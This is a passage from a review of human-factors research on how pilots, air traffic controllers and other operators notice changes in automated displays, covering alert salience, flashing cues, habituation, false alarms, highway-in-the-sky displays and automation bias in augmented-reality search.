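Li and colleagues interpret the shorter fixations as a sign that people understood the display faster, and the larger number of fixations as a sign that they distributed their attention better. Neither interpretation is reliable without the callouts. As Li and colleagues note, people may look at something for a long time because it is important or because it is hard to read. They also describe a pattern in which people look quickly from one instrument to another without taking in what the instruments show. Short fixations could therefore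 accompany either good or bad monitoring.

The number of fixations and their average duration are also not fully independent measures. People watched the same recording with both displays, so shorter fixations left time for more of them. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly the same total fixation time for each display, about 34 seconds with the standard display and 32 seconds with the borders, so the higher count may not need a separate explanation.

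Where those fixations fell matters more for monitoring, but the averages cover the whole display. The researchers' heat maps, which colour a display by how long people look at each part, give some indication of where people looked. Their gaze was scattered widely around the annunciator with the standard display, but concentrated on the bordered values when there were borders. With the borders, people may therefore have looked at the annunciator less while noticing more of its changes. If so, a researcher who judged monitoring by dwell share on the annunciator would have concluded that the borders made it worse.

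Li, White and colleagues (2016), in *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes on flight mode*, moved the flight mode annunciator from the primary flight display to the glareshield, the ledge below the windshield, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The 19 participants were professional pilots, private pilots and aerospace engineers. With the annunciator on the glareshield, their fixations were shorter on average and their pupils were smaller, which the researchers took as a sign of lower workload. They concluded that the new position was better and could improve pilots' awareness of modes, but noted that the sample was small.

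Smaller pupils make it more likely that the shorter fixations reflect easier reading, but pupils might also be smaller if people paid less attention to the modes. It is impossible to tell these explanations apart without knowing how many mode changes people noticed in each position.

Moving the labels to the glareshield puts them beside the mode control panel, where pilots select the autopilot's modes and targets, rather than beside the airspeed and altitude. This should make it easier to confirm that the autopilot has accepted a command, because the pilot is already looking at the panel. Pilots are most likely to miss changes that the automation makes by itself, and the new position may do little to help with these, since pilots have no reason to look at the panel when they occur.

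### A panel that needed watching

One alternative to relying on a border is to add a separate display that lists every change, which people can consult whenever they have time. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tested such a list in a simulation of naval air defence. The panel, called CHEX (for "Change History EXplicit"), sat to the right of a radar screen and logged each change in an aircraft's behaviour, with the newest at the top. Selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the radar. No sound accompanied new entries. In earlier research, CHEX had outperformed several other aids, including instant replays and markers with sounds, but the participants only had to detect changes.

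In the first experiment, 51 students classified aircraft as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile, judged how soon the hostile ones would reach their ship, and fired missiles at them. While they worked, some aircraft that had seemed harmless turned hostile. A change counted as missed if the student took no action on that aircraft within 15 seconds. Twenty-five of the students had the panel. In the second experiment, 39 other students only had to press a button when an aircraft turned hostile, and 19 of them had the panel.

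| | Several tasks | Change detection only |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the panel on missed changes | No significant difference | Far fewer missed |
| Mental load with panel, out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Mental load without panel, out of 10 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Viewing time spent on panel | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Aircraft selected through panel | 12.5% | 45.5% |

When students had several tasks, they missed 14.9% of the critical changes with the panel and 13.2% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points fewer misses with the panel to 5 points more, so the panel could have done moderate harm but could hardly have helped. It had a clearer effect on the students' main job, where hostile aircraft hit the ship significantly more often with the panel than without it.

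Eye tracking showed that students with the panel were more likely to look at a critical change and still miss it. They looked at almost the same share of these changes as students without the panel, 88% compared with 89%, which suggests that the panel didn't harm detection by drawing their eyes away. Vallières and colleagues think that it overloaded the students' attention, leaving them less able to make sense of what they saw.

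That explanation is plausible, but part of the effect could come from how the researchers counted looks. A change counted as looked at if a fixation of at least a tenth of a second fell within 50 pixels of either the aircraft or its entry in the panel. A glance at the top of the list might count as a look at an entry that the student never read. The control group had no list, so this could happen only to students with the panel. But the overall share of changes looked at was no higher with the panel, so this miscounting probably isn't the whole explanation.

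The students spent 2.4% of their viewing time on the panel, or about six seconds of a four-minute scenario. The panel logged 33 changes in that scenario, of which only eight were critical, so students had less than a fifth of a second to read each change. They couldn't have read most of the list, and three quarters of what they did read would have been irrelevant. In SEEV terms, the panel was a new source that competed with the radar for looks, required an eye movement to the side of the screen, and was useful for only one of the students' tasks.

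When detecting changes was their only task, students could look at the panel almost five times as much, and it helped them. The results fit the explanation that the panel helps only people with attention to spare, but they don't prove it, because the experiments also differed in other ways. In the second experiment, the computer classified the aircraft, and the panel turned entries grey once the student had reported them, which made the list easier to use.

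Vallières and colleagues suggest ranking the changes by importance, or showing them on the radar itself instead of in a separate panel. The second option would apply the same idea as the green borders, since operators already have to look at the aircraft. But it would lose the lasting record that a list provides. A pilot who looks a minute after a border disappears finds no trace of it. A mark that stayed on the aircraft's symbol until the operator selected it would have both advantages, as long as the computer marked only the important changes. Marking all 33 would move the list's clutter onto the radar.

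## Making changes in automation easier to notice

The green border around the airspeed may have helped simply because it was conspicuous, and designers can make an indicator more conspicuous without moving it. An indicator has *steady salience* if it always looks different from its surroundings, for example because it is the largest or the only red item on the panel. People look at such an indicator more often, whether or not anything has happened. An indicator has *onset salience* if something appears, flashes or moves when its state changes, which can draw the eye at that moment.

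In the SEEV model, an indicator that is always salient continually draws gaze from other tasks, whereas an onset does so only when there is something new to see. Onsets should therefore suit automation indicators, which rarely change, but they work only if people notice them while looking elsewhere.

Steady salience can strongly affect how people respond to things they are already looking at. *When information security depends on font size* (Ebert, Ackermann and Bearth, 2022) reports an online experiment with 1,486 people in which a warning was added to the banner that asks website visitors to accept tracking cookies. Larger type in the warning raised the proportion of people who protected themselves by roughly 65%. But those people had to deal with the banner anyway, whereas someone flying by hand may not look at an automated gauge for half a minute.

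### Colour compared with flashing

Thackray and Touchstone (1990), in *Effects of Monitoring under High and Low Taskload on Detection*, compared steady colour with flashing in people busy with another task. Sixty-four students watched a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours. Their main job was to spot aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, and they lost part of a bonus if an alarm repeatedly went off before they spotted the conflict. They also had to report small triangles, which represented light aircraft that had entered the airspace without permission. Only eight triangles appeared, among green dots of similar size, and each stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. Each student saw one type of triangle.

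| Triangle | Average detection time | Missed, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady green | 18.0 s | 11 |
| Steady red | 10.4 s | 4 |
| Flashing green | 5.3 s | 1 |
| Flashing red | 3.2 s | 0 |

The detection times include each miss as 90 seconds, which slightly exaggerates the differences. With misses excluded, flashing still cut detection time by 61%.

A steady triangle has only one brief onset, when it suddenly appears. Someone who blinks or moves their eyes at that instant can miss it, and then has to come across the triangle while scanning. A triangle that flashes four times a second, as these did, repeats its onset until the person responds.

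The effect of workload supports this explanation. Half the students had only 26 seconds to find a conflict before the alarm went off, while the others had 90. Students with less time took longer to find steady triangles, and colour didn't prevent this, but they found flashing triangles as quickly as the others. Detection also slowed in the second hour, though less so for flashing triangles. Whenever students missed a triangle, video recordings showed that their eyes were open and scanning the display, so they hadn't dozed off.

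### The green box

Airliners already use an onset cue for mode changes. When the autopilot enters a new mode, a green box appears around the label on the flight mode annunciator for a few seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends this kind of cue, such as boxing and flashing for about ten seconds, when a mode that was waiting to engage becomes active. Yet Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes Boeing researchers as saying that pilots miss 30–40% of the changes marked by the box.

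Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers made the autopilot change its vertical mode without a command from the pilot. The annunciator showed every change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended flight path. Something similar happened to the crew of a Boeing 737 in 2007, when turbulence from another aircraft's wake knocked the autopilot out of the mode that was turning the aircraft to its assigned heading. Neither pilot realised they had flown past the heading until a controller corrected them, when they were about 70° off course.

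People usually notice a sudden onset on a plain, still screen. A cockpit display makes this harder in several ways.

A signal is harder to notice the farther it is from where a person is looking, because peripheral vision is poor at detail and colour. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, cite evidence that people perceive green very badly but yellow well at 30° from their point of gaze. They also cite research showing that people detect motion in the periphery better than colour or shape. A thin, static green box is therefore a poor signal for a pilot looking out of the window, because the instruments can then be more than 20° from the pilot's point of gaze.

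Clutter puts other edges and labels near the label that changes, which makes the box harder to pick out. Moving elements also mask the box, because peripheral vision registers an onset as a sudden local change in brightness, and rolling altitude digits or a sliding speed scale produce such changes all the time. If those elements are also green, colour doesn't distinguish the box from them either.

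In a 2004 experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter, people had to notice simulated mode changes on displays that differed in clutter, spatial layout and the salience of the change, according to Wickens and colleagues. Modellers later used the experiment to tune N-SEEV. Sarter describes related work by the same group in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*. People detected significantly fewer onsets when the background contained moving objects of a similar colour, which Sarter describes as typical of modern flight decks. A designer who tests a green box on an otherwise empty screen will therefore overestimate how well it works on a flight deck.

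### Cues designed for peripheral vision

The same properties of peripheral vision suggest that a better cue would be large, change in brightness or move, and require no reading. In *Peripheral visual feedback*, Nikolic and Sarter (2001) compared two such cues with the existing annunciator. One was a more salient version of the annunciator, and the other was a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator while the automation changed modes without their command. Their workload ranged from letting the autopilot fly to managing the automation themselves, and they also had to report other events, such as nearby traffic.

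Pilots detected more mode changes and responded faster with either peripheral cue than with the standard display. The cues interfered with the pilots' other visual tasks no more than the standard display did, and according to Sarter, flight path tracking and traffic detection did not suffer. This result is better than the SEEV formula would suggest. A strip that pilots can see without moving their eyes does not draw their gaze away from other displays, at least until they decide to look at the annunciator.

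Pilots could also tell from the cue's colour which of two mode changes had happened. They misidentified only one of the 576 changes in the two peripheral conditions. The 576 include changes that the pilots never noticed, so the error rate for noticed changes was slightly higher, but colour clearly worked as a code for two modes. An aircraft with 25 modes would need far more colours than people can reliably tell apart in peripheral vision.

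When the pilots were busiest, they still missed many changes with the peripheral cues. In a companion study, Sklar and Sarter used small vibrating devices on the wrist instead, and pilots detected nearly every change even under high workload. Pilots can feel a vibration wherever they are looking and whatever else is moving on the screen. They were slightly worse at telling which change had occurred, confusing 7 of 168 when the signal was the position of the vibration on the wrist. A designer could use vibration to get the pilot's attention and colour to identify the change.

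In both studies, the pilots knew that detecting mode changes was part of their job. The results therefore show that people can perceive these cues while doing other work, but probably overstate how often a pilot would notice one after months without an unexpected mode change.

### Five alerts on a radar screen

Imbert and colleagues tested the drawbacks of a stronger cue more carefully. Thirty people who worked in French air traffic control research, mostly engineers but including five controllers, guided one aircraft along a route by entering commands. Occasionally an alert appeared on another aircraft at least 15° away, and they had to click on it. Each person saw five alert designs, eight times each.

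| Design | What appeared | Missed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Steady orange-red text in the aircraft's label | 20 |
| Blinking colour | Text that disappeared for a fifth of each second | 21 |
| Box | Text, with four yellow chevrons pulsing outwards around the label | 0 |
| Halo | Circles that shrank from the guided aircraft onto the other one | 0 |
| Mask | Rest of the screen darkened while the aircraft's symbol shook | 0 |

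French controllers were already using the first two designs on their radar screens, with steady text for minor warnings and blinking text for possible collisions. Blinking made no measurable difference to how often people missed an alert. People also took about three seconds longer to respond to these two designs than to the others, more than twice as long. They missed alerts and responded slowly even though alerts came about every 30 seconds and the instructions gave them priority over guiding the aircraft. If alerts were rare, people would probably miss more than 8% of those shown in coloured text.

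The three animated designs had no misses in 240 alerts, but could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%. They differed clearly in their effect on the main task. People guided their aircraft less accurately with the mask than with either kind of text or the box, and less accurately with the halo than with the blinking text or the box. The mask kept the rest of the screen dark for 20 seconds unless the person responded, and participants complained that it forced them to interrupt work that might be more important. They also thought it would be hard to manage if two alerts came at once.

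The halo helps people notice distant alerts because its circles start where they are already looking and lead their eyes to the alert. It was one of the two fastest designs, but the circles cross a screen already full of information. Imbert and colleagues preferred the box, which caught people's attention nearly as quickly without making them worse at guiding the aircraft. They suggested keeping the halo and mask for extreme emergencies.

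It is less clear why the box worked, because the experiment didn't vary its color, size and movement separately. The box was yellow where the text was red, covered a larger area and moved. The other aircraft on the screen stood still, so little else competed with the moving chevrons for attention. Movement might help less on a real radar screen or flight display, where other things move too.

The failure of blinking text seems to contradict Thackray and Touchstone, who found flashing far better than colour. The type of flashing probably explains the difference. Their triangles flashed four times a second and were dark half the time, whereas the radar text blinked once a second, was visible for most of that second, and took up only part of the label. Thackray and Touchstone also cite a 1984 experiment by Nesthus in which people found high-contrast symbols faster than symbols that flashed once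 a second. Nesthus pointed out that a symbol flashing at that rate looks steady for the first half-second. A specification for a flashing warning therefore needs to include the flash rate, how long the warning is visible in each cycle, and how much of the symbol or label flashes.

The two experiments also gave different results for distance. Thackray and Touchstone found that steady triangles took longer to detect near the corners of the screen but that flashing ones did not. Imbert and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to alerts more than 23° away, and by a similar proportion for all five designs. Flashing triangles took only about four seconds to detect on average. Even if people had taken twice as long to detect those in the corners, the difference would have been under three seconds, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of that size. It would therefore be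 unwise to assume that a flashing cue works equally well anywhere.

Distance from the point of gaze did not affect how often people missed the radar alerts. They missed 23 of the alerts at 20° and 18 of those at 30°. Both distances are well into peripheral vision, so the extra 10° may have made little difference. The comparison doesn't show how often people would miss an alert at 5°.

### Highlighting some events and not others

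People may come to depend on a cue that works, which could matter when some critical events have no cue. Wu and Feit (2024) created this situation in *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks*. Participants monitored four simulated delivery drones and pressed the space bar when one of them got into a critical situation. The icon for the problem turned yellow in about half of these cases and was not highlighted in the rest. The researchers also stopped the task at random times to ask about the state of each drone, which gave people a reason to keep checking all of them. Twenty-eight of the 30 participants provided usable data.

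People looked at highlighted icons sooner than at unhighlighted ones. On average they took about a second to notice a highlight, and within four seconds some of their attention had moved elsewhere. As expected of an onset cue, the highlight changed when people looked but made no significant difference to how many times they looked at the icon, how long they looked or how often they came back to it.

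People took longer to first look at the unhighlighted icons, but the experiment can't show whether the highlights caused the delay. Everyone saw a mixture of highlighted and unhighlighted events, so no group monitored the drones without highlights. People may have looked at the unhighlighted icons as quickly as they would have if nothing had been highlighted. Or they may have learned to wait for yellow, which would have made the unhighlighted half of the events harder to notice. These explanations have opposite implications for a designer whose system can highlight only some of its problems.

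Wu and Feit also found that two existing models for predicting where people look, one based on still images and the other on video, could not reproduce the rise and fall of attention after a highlight. Their own model did better because it took the position and timing of the highlight as inputs. Designers who check a layout with ordinary saliency software may therefore learn which items stand out in general, but not whether people will notice a change.

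### Failures that trigger no cue

Designers can attach a cue only to events that some part of the system detects. In the original gauge task, the red warning light stayed off during every automation failure, so making it larger, brighter or flash faster would not have helped people notice any of them.

Foroughi and colleagues had 96 people monitor automated displays that sometimes missed real events and sometimes gave false alarms. People failed to catch the misses about 2.5 times as often as the false alarms. They were also worse at detecting the automation's errors when their workload was high. A false alarm gives people something to check, but after a miss they have to find the event themselves, and the absence of an alert suggests that nothing has happened.

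One solution is to base the cue on the result rather than on the automation's reported status. Rosenkrans describes another incident from 2007, in which the first officer of a DC-9 accidentally knocked the autopilot out of altitude-hold mode while cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe. The aircraft began to climb slowly, and turbulence hid the movement from the crew. A separate alert went off when they were 250 feet too high, and the first officer disconnected the autopilot and descended. The alert worked because it depended on the aircraft's altitude, regardless of the autopilot's mode.

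A system can also warn people before it reaches its limits. An autopilot may hold the wings level for a long time against ice on one wing or a fuel imbalance, then disconnect and leave the pilot with an aircraft that rolls sharply. The US guidance suggests a warning sound while the autopilot can still hold the wings level, an approach specialists call "bark before bite". This works even if the autopilot can't detect the ice, because it only has to detect that it has been pushing the controls to one side for too long.

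When no monitor detects a failure, a display that is always salient may be more useful than a signal that appears suddenly. Making the gauge easier to see, or marking its normal range clearly, helps people whether or not the automation has detected a problem. Making the green "OK" light more salient could hinder them, because it draws their eyes to an indicator that is wrong during such a failure.

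### Cues that people learn to ignore

People respond less to a cue the more often they see it, an effect called *habituation*. The best measurements come from computer security warnings. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at such warnings and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

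In both cases, people may still have noticed the warnings, since someone who has read a message twice doesn't need 15 seconds to recognise it. The danger is that they will mistake a different message for the same one. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which people saw the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% immediately recognised the change. Similarly, a pilot who has seen the green box hundreds of times could see that the mode has changed but not realise that this time it is the wrong mode.

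Vance and colleagues followed people for longer than earlier researchers had. Over a five-day working week, participants' brain activity and eye movements showed declining attention to warnings. Their attention recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Both declines were much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance, for example by gaining a symbol, turning red, shaking or zooming in.

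That remedy is awkward for automated indicators because their colours and shapes have meanings. If a mode change were sometimes green and sometimes red, pilots could no longer use colour to identify it, as they did accurately in Nikolic and Sarter's experiment. A designer could vary a cue's movement while keeping its colour and wording constant, but nobody in these studies tried that on people supervising automation. The cues would also have to be fairly frequent for habituation to matter, since people have little chance to get used to a warning that appears once a year.

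People may also notice a cue but ignore it because earlier ones were often false alarms. False alarms are hard to avoid when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in only 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If there is one fault in every 1,000 checks, the monitor will produce about ten false alarms for each real one, so someone who ignores an alarm will be right more than 90% of the time.

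Imbert and colleagues cite research showing that operators are less likely to attend to alerts that are frequent and often false. They also cite work that questions this "cry wolf" effect, so false alarms may not all be equally harmful. People may keep responding to an alarm if they can check it with a quick look at the data.

Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real faults. Foroughi and colleagues found that people were worst at catching these misses. The 2.5 to 1 ratio is a reason to accept some false alarms, but it doesn't show how many, because it doesn't measure how much harm each kind of error does or how people would respond after months of false alarms.

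A cue can also show how likely a failure is. Sarter describes *likelihood alarms*, which Sorkin and colleagues developed in the 1980s to indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, these helped operators more than on/off alarms did in deciding whether to interrupt their work. The monitoring system can then stay sensitive to possible failures without using its strongest signal for each one.

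The green box has a milder version of the same problem. It is almost never false, but it usually marks a change that the pilot has just selected or was expecting, so most of the time the pilot learns nothing new from it. A designer could keep a small box for those changes and use a larger, moving cue for changes that don't match anything the crew has selected or programmed. The aircraft's computers would have to work out which changes the crew expects, and they would sometimes be wrong.

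## Compelling displays and cues that hide unexpected events

A cue or a useful display that holds people's attention may stop them from noticing events that nobody thought to mark. People can miss these events in different ways, and a design that prevents one kind of miss may not prevent another.

### Three ways to miss an event

Sometimes people miss an event because they never look at it, as probably happened to most of the anaesthetists who missed the falling heart rate. A closer display or a stronger onset can help in these cases because both make people more likely to look.

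People can also look straight at something and fail to see it because their attention is set for something else. This *inattentional blindness* probably affected the pilots who never saw the obstacle on the runway behind their HUD symbols. *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling* (Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir, 2005) says the usual explanation is that perceptual grouping separates HUD symbols from the scene. An eye tracker may still record a look at the runway, so a high dwell share doesn't prove that a pilot would see an obstacle there.

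Attentional tunneling depends on how long a person attends to one source. Iani and Wickens (2004), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, cite a 1972 airliner crash in the Florida Everglades that killed about 100 people. The crew became so absorbed in a faulty landing gear indicator that they didn't notice the aircraft slowly descending. They had also accidentally disconnected the autopilot and missed a low-altitude alert.

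Tunneling can cause either of the other two kinds of miss, since the eyes may stay on one display, or may move to another while attention stays on the first. To show that tunneling occurred, a researcher needs evidence not only of a miss but also that the person stayed on something else for too long. Tunneling can also happen without an attractive display. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists HUDs and compelling 3D displays among the causes of tunneling, along with dealing with a fault and complacency about automation.

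### A highway in the sky

A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route as a row of boxes in perspective, and the pilot steers through them. The boxes often appear over *synthetic vision*, a computer-generated picture of the terrain ahead. A marker may show where the aircraft will be in a few seconds, so the pilot can correct height and direction together by keeping the marker inside the next box.

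In the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots using this display missed 55% of first-ever events outside the cockpit, compared with 33% for pilots without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported test, is about 6 to 38 percentage points. Wickens and colleagues excluded events inside the cockpit and events after the first, because they had too little data on some of these and including the others would have blurred the effect of looking down. The comparison is therefore limited to the events for which the display should do the most harm.

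Wickens and Alexander found a similar difference in 2009 when they summarised seven experiments in a flight training device with a wide view of the outside world. *Display Compellingness*, a 2018 review by Wickens and Yeh for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method. Pilots flew with either synthetic vision and a highway or conventional instruments, both displayed on the panel. During routine flight, a hazard such as a blimp or an uncrewed aircraft appeared outside but on none of the navigation displays. Pilots missed 52% of these hazards with the highway and 28% without it. This comparison is better controlled than the pooled one because the setting stayed much the same. However, the two analyses probably share some experiments, so they aren't independent evidence.

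Eye tracking in one of the seven experiments suggested that pilots missed more events outside because they spent more time looking at the highway display. Even a small shift in gaze could be enough to raise the miss rate. In the simplified N-SEEV calculation, a 33% miss rate corresponds to about 7% of fixations landing outside, and a 55% miss rate to about 4%. Researchers usually call the highway effect tunneling, but pilots could miss this many events without staring at the display for long at any one time.

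Looking down isn't the whole explanation. Wickens and Yeh describe an experiment by Fadden, Ververs and Wickens (2001) that compared the highway on a HUD with conventional landing guidance on a HUD. Pilots with the highway noticed other aircraft 11% more accurately but took 1.3 seconds longer. They also took about four seconds longer to notice that the runway was out of line with the guidance. Both groups had their guidance head-up, so inattentional blindness is a plausible reason for the delays. But the four-second delay was only marginally significant, and the highway group was better at noticing a blocked runway exit, though not significantly.

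The harm found in the seven experiments applies only to hazards that the display leaves out. Most other aircraft would normally appear on a traffic display, and there is evidence that synthetic terrain helps pilots avoid the ground. Showing more hazards would help, but a display can't show one that no sensor or database has recorded. Pilots may also neglect a neighbouring display. Wickens and Yeh cite an experiment in which an immersive 3D view made pilots worse at detecting traffic shown on a separate screen.

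Wickens and colleagues also used their model to predict how new cockpit procedures would affect a pilot flying alone. The model predicted that a pilot who had to monitor a traffic display to stay clear of other aircraft would miss 52% of completely unexpected outside events. Adding an engine failure raised that to 83%. The modellers represented the mental demands of the failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's field of view, so the 83% figure depends heavily on how much they narrowed it.

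### Pilots who noticed more with the tunnel

Iani and Wickens (2007) found the opposite in an experiment with 40 pilots, reported in a journal article also called *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*. The pilots flew three curved approaches in a simulator with synthetic terrain on the panel. Half had a tunnel of green boxes, and the other half got the same guidance as written heading and altitude commands. A small map in the lower right corner of the display showed the route and the weather.

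On the third approach, one of the storms on the map changed direction. About 45 seconds later, the pilots had to choose between a short path to the runway and a longer detour. The map was rotating, and the storm moved so slowly that nobody could see the moment it turned. Half the pilots also heard a radio call about a thunderstorm. For half, the storm was severe and heading for the short path, while for the rest it was moderate and would not cross that path.

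| | Tunnel | Written commands |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the change, map only | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Noticed the change, map and radio call | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Took the short path, map only | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Took the short path, map and radio call | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Overall, 60% of pilots with the tunnel reported noticing the change, compared with 20% of the others. The researchers asked only after the flight, and a pilot who had heard about a thunderstorm might have wrongly remembered noticing it earlier. They tried to exclude pilots who noticed only after the call, but had to rely on the pilots' memories of the order. The results for the map alone avoid this problem, but a difference as large as four against none would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

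The tunnel made much less difference to what the pilots did. Eleven of the 20 with the tunnel took the short path, compared with 13 of the others. Noticing the change helped only if the pilot understood what it meant for the route.

The event's location probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier experiments. The storm was on the same panel display as the tunnel, whereas the blimps were outside. Watching the weather was also part of the pilots' job, even though it hadn't changed on the first two approaches. Iani and Wickens offer both explanations. The pilots were also flying in simulated cloud, so they had no reason to divide their attention between the panel and the window.

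The storm's importance had no significant effect on whether pilots noticed it. Importance affected their choice of path only when they heard the radio call. Of the ten pilots who heard the call about severe weather, eight took the detour. But these pilots were told to "make alternate eastbound approach", while those who heard the other call were told only that there was a storm in the area, so the pilots who took the detour may have been following an instruction rather than responding to the greater threat.

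The tunnel also made flying much easier. Pilots using it strayed from the path by an average of 15 metres, compared with 203 metres for pilots who had to read commands. Iani and Wickens suggest that the tunnel left pilots more attention for the weather. A slow change in a storm's direction fits this explanation, because people can notice it only by remembering where the storm was and comparing its position over several looks.

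Iani and Wickens also concluded that the severe storm interrupted pilots with the tunnel more easily than pilots without it, because their tracking error grew each second by about 20% of its earlier level, compared with 5% for pilots without the tunnel. These percentages are misleading because the tunnel group started with much smaller errors. If each group's error just before the change matched its average for the flight, the error grew by about 3 metres per second with the tunnel and 11 without it.

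*A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (Lewis, 2025) used the same task battery as the complacency experiments and varied how compelling and how difficult a task was. Difficulty had the stronger effect on tunneling. People did worst on the competing task when the other one was both compelling and difficult, and this combination also impaired their response to a rare event at the end of the session. A highway display may therefore have two opposing effects. It gives pilots a reason to look at the panel, but it also makes flying easier, which leaves them more attention for anything they know they should check.

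### When the arrow points to the wrong object

A highway shows the pilot where to go, but augmented reality can also mark an object, such as a possible threat that a computer has identified. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the computer identifies the wrong object.

They placed 48 objects made of coloured toy blocks around a room. The 56 participants, all students, wore a headset that showed a picture of one object for five seconds, and then they had to find it. They searched without help and with three kinds of cue:

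- an arrow that always pointed towards the object as they turned their heads
- a small map of the room with the object's position marked
- a picture of the object that stayed in view

For 28 of the students, the cues were always correct. For the other 28, a similar object replaced the target on two of every 12 trials. The arrow and the map then led to the lookalike, and the correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present". The researchers had warned these students that the cues might be wrong.

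Without a cue, people answered correctly about 65% of the time. The arrow made them about ten seconds faster and more accurate overall, but very few rejected the lookalike when the arrow pointed to it. The next table gives the results for the arrow and the picture.

| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the target was present | 89% | 80% |
| Correct when a lookalike replaced it | 13% | 43% |
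| Average time before choosing wrongly | 11 s | 38 s |
| Average time before correctly choosing "not present" | 41 s | 52 s |

(The two times are for lookalike trials. The paper also gives 57% as the share of correct responses with the picture, but 43% fits its other figures better.)

With the cue wrong on two trials in 12, these figures imply that people were right 76% of the time with the arrow and 74% with the picture. If accuracy on each kind of trial stayed the same, the arrow would be better overall as long as it was right more than about 77% of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equal, but in a military search, choosing the wrong object could be far worse than failing to find the right one.

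Warden and colleagues interpret the results as automation bias, in which people follow the most effective cue without properly checking the object. They had expected the arrow to produce more of this bias because it was more realistic and immersive. But the map was neither, and people did almost as badly with it when it was wrong. The picture also differed from both because it still showed the true target on the lookalike trials, so people could compare it directly with what they had found. With the arrow or the map, they had to rely on memory. The experiment shows that people often follow a wrong location cue, but not that realism makes them do it.

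It also did not test whether people miss objects that have no cue, since each trial had only one target. On that question, Warden and colleagues cite experiments by Yeh and colleagues. In one, soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time and appeared either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped more than the handheld cue when it was right, but hurt performance more when it marked a harmless object. People using headset cues also detected fewer high-priority threats that had no cue.

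A simple model of search shows why the help and the harm go together. If people check objects one by one until they find the target, the average search time is

search time = *a* + *nT*/2

Here *n* is the number of objects, *T* is the time needed to check each one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. With 48 objects, people check about 24 on average. A perfectly accurate arrow reduces this to one, so the time becomes *a* + *T*. Warden and colleagues estimate *T* at about 0.4 seconds, so skipping 23 objects saves about nine seconds, close to the ten-second saving they observed.

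Nearly all the time saved therefore comes from skipping objects. If one of the skipped objects were an unmarked threat, someone searching without a cue would have about an even chance of finding it before the target, while someone who followed the arrow and then stopped would have almost no chance. In this account, people could miss the threat without any tunneling because they never look at it. Designers could ask people to keep searching after finding the marked object, but that would lose much of the time saved.

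### Can anyone measure "compelling"?

Engineers and regulators often describe displays like these as compelling. Wickens and Yeh define a compelling display as one that draws attention at the expense of other displays and tasks, but admit that the description "is not quantifiable". Iani and Wickens had already pointed out that the term can become circular. If people call a display compelling because it resists interruption, they can't then explain the resistance by saying that the display is compelling.

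To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to say in advance which features make a display compelling. Wickens and Yeh list realism, motion, colour, an immersive 3D view and a head-up position. These can be varied in an experiment, but they have little in common and often change together. For example, adding a tunnel changes how the display looks, what information it gives and how hard it is to fly.

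Where people look doesn't show whether a display is too compelling either. Wickens and Yeh describe an experiment in which crews taxied in poor visibility with an electronic map. When the map showed the aircraft's own position as a moving symbol, captains looked at it far more, almost as much as they looked outside. But they taxied just as well and responded just as well when the symbol unexpectedly failed. Wickens and Yeh conclude that the captains may have looked at the map because it was useful. To call their looking excessive, a researcher would need to know how much looking was right, the same problem Moray and Inagaki raised about complacency.

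Missed events are better evidence of harm, but each pilot can be tested with a truly surprising event only once. An experiment would need about 65 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 28% and 52%. Wickens and Yeh therefore propose adding a rating scale, modelled on one that pilots already use to rate workload. Pilots would rate a display after flying with it in a simulator, ideally alongside an ordinary display for comparison.

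Such a scale would be inexpensive and could identify displays that pilots find hard to look away from. It's less likely to show what they missed, because people can't report an event they never noticed. Researchers would have to show that the ratings predict missed events before anyone relied on the scale.

### Is salience to blame?

If a display's salience causes people to miss unexpected events, making the display brighter or bolder without changing its content should make them miss more. Bright HUD symbols do make aircraft behind them harder to see, but Wickens and Yeh attribute this to masking, in which the symbols physically hide what is behind them, so it isn't evidence that salient symbols hold attention. Dimming the symbols should make the aircraft easier to see regardless of what the pilot is attending to.

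The value of the information explains the highway results better than salience does. A pilot with a highway can learn more from one look at the main display and has less need to look elsewhere. The model that Wickens and colleagues used reproduced almost all of the difference in miss rates without making the display more salient, so salience isn't needed to explain the difference, though it may still contribute.

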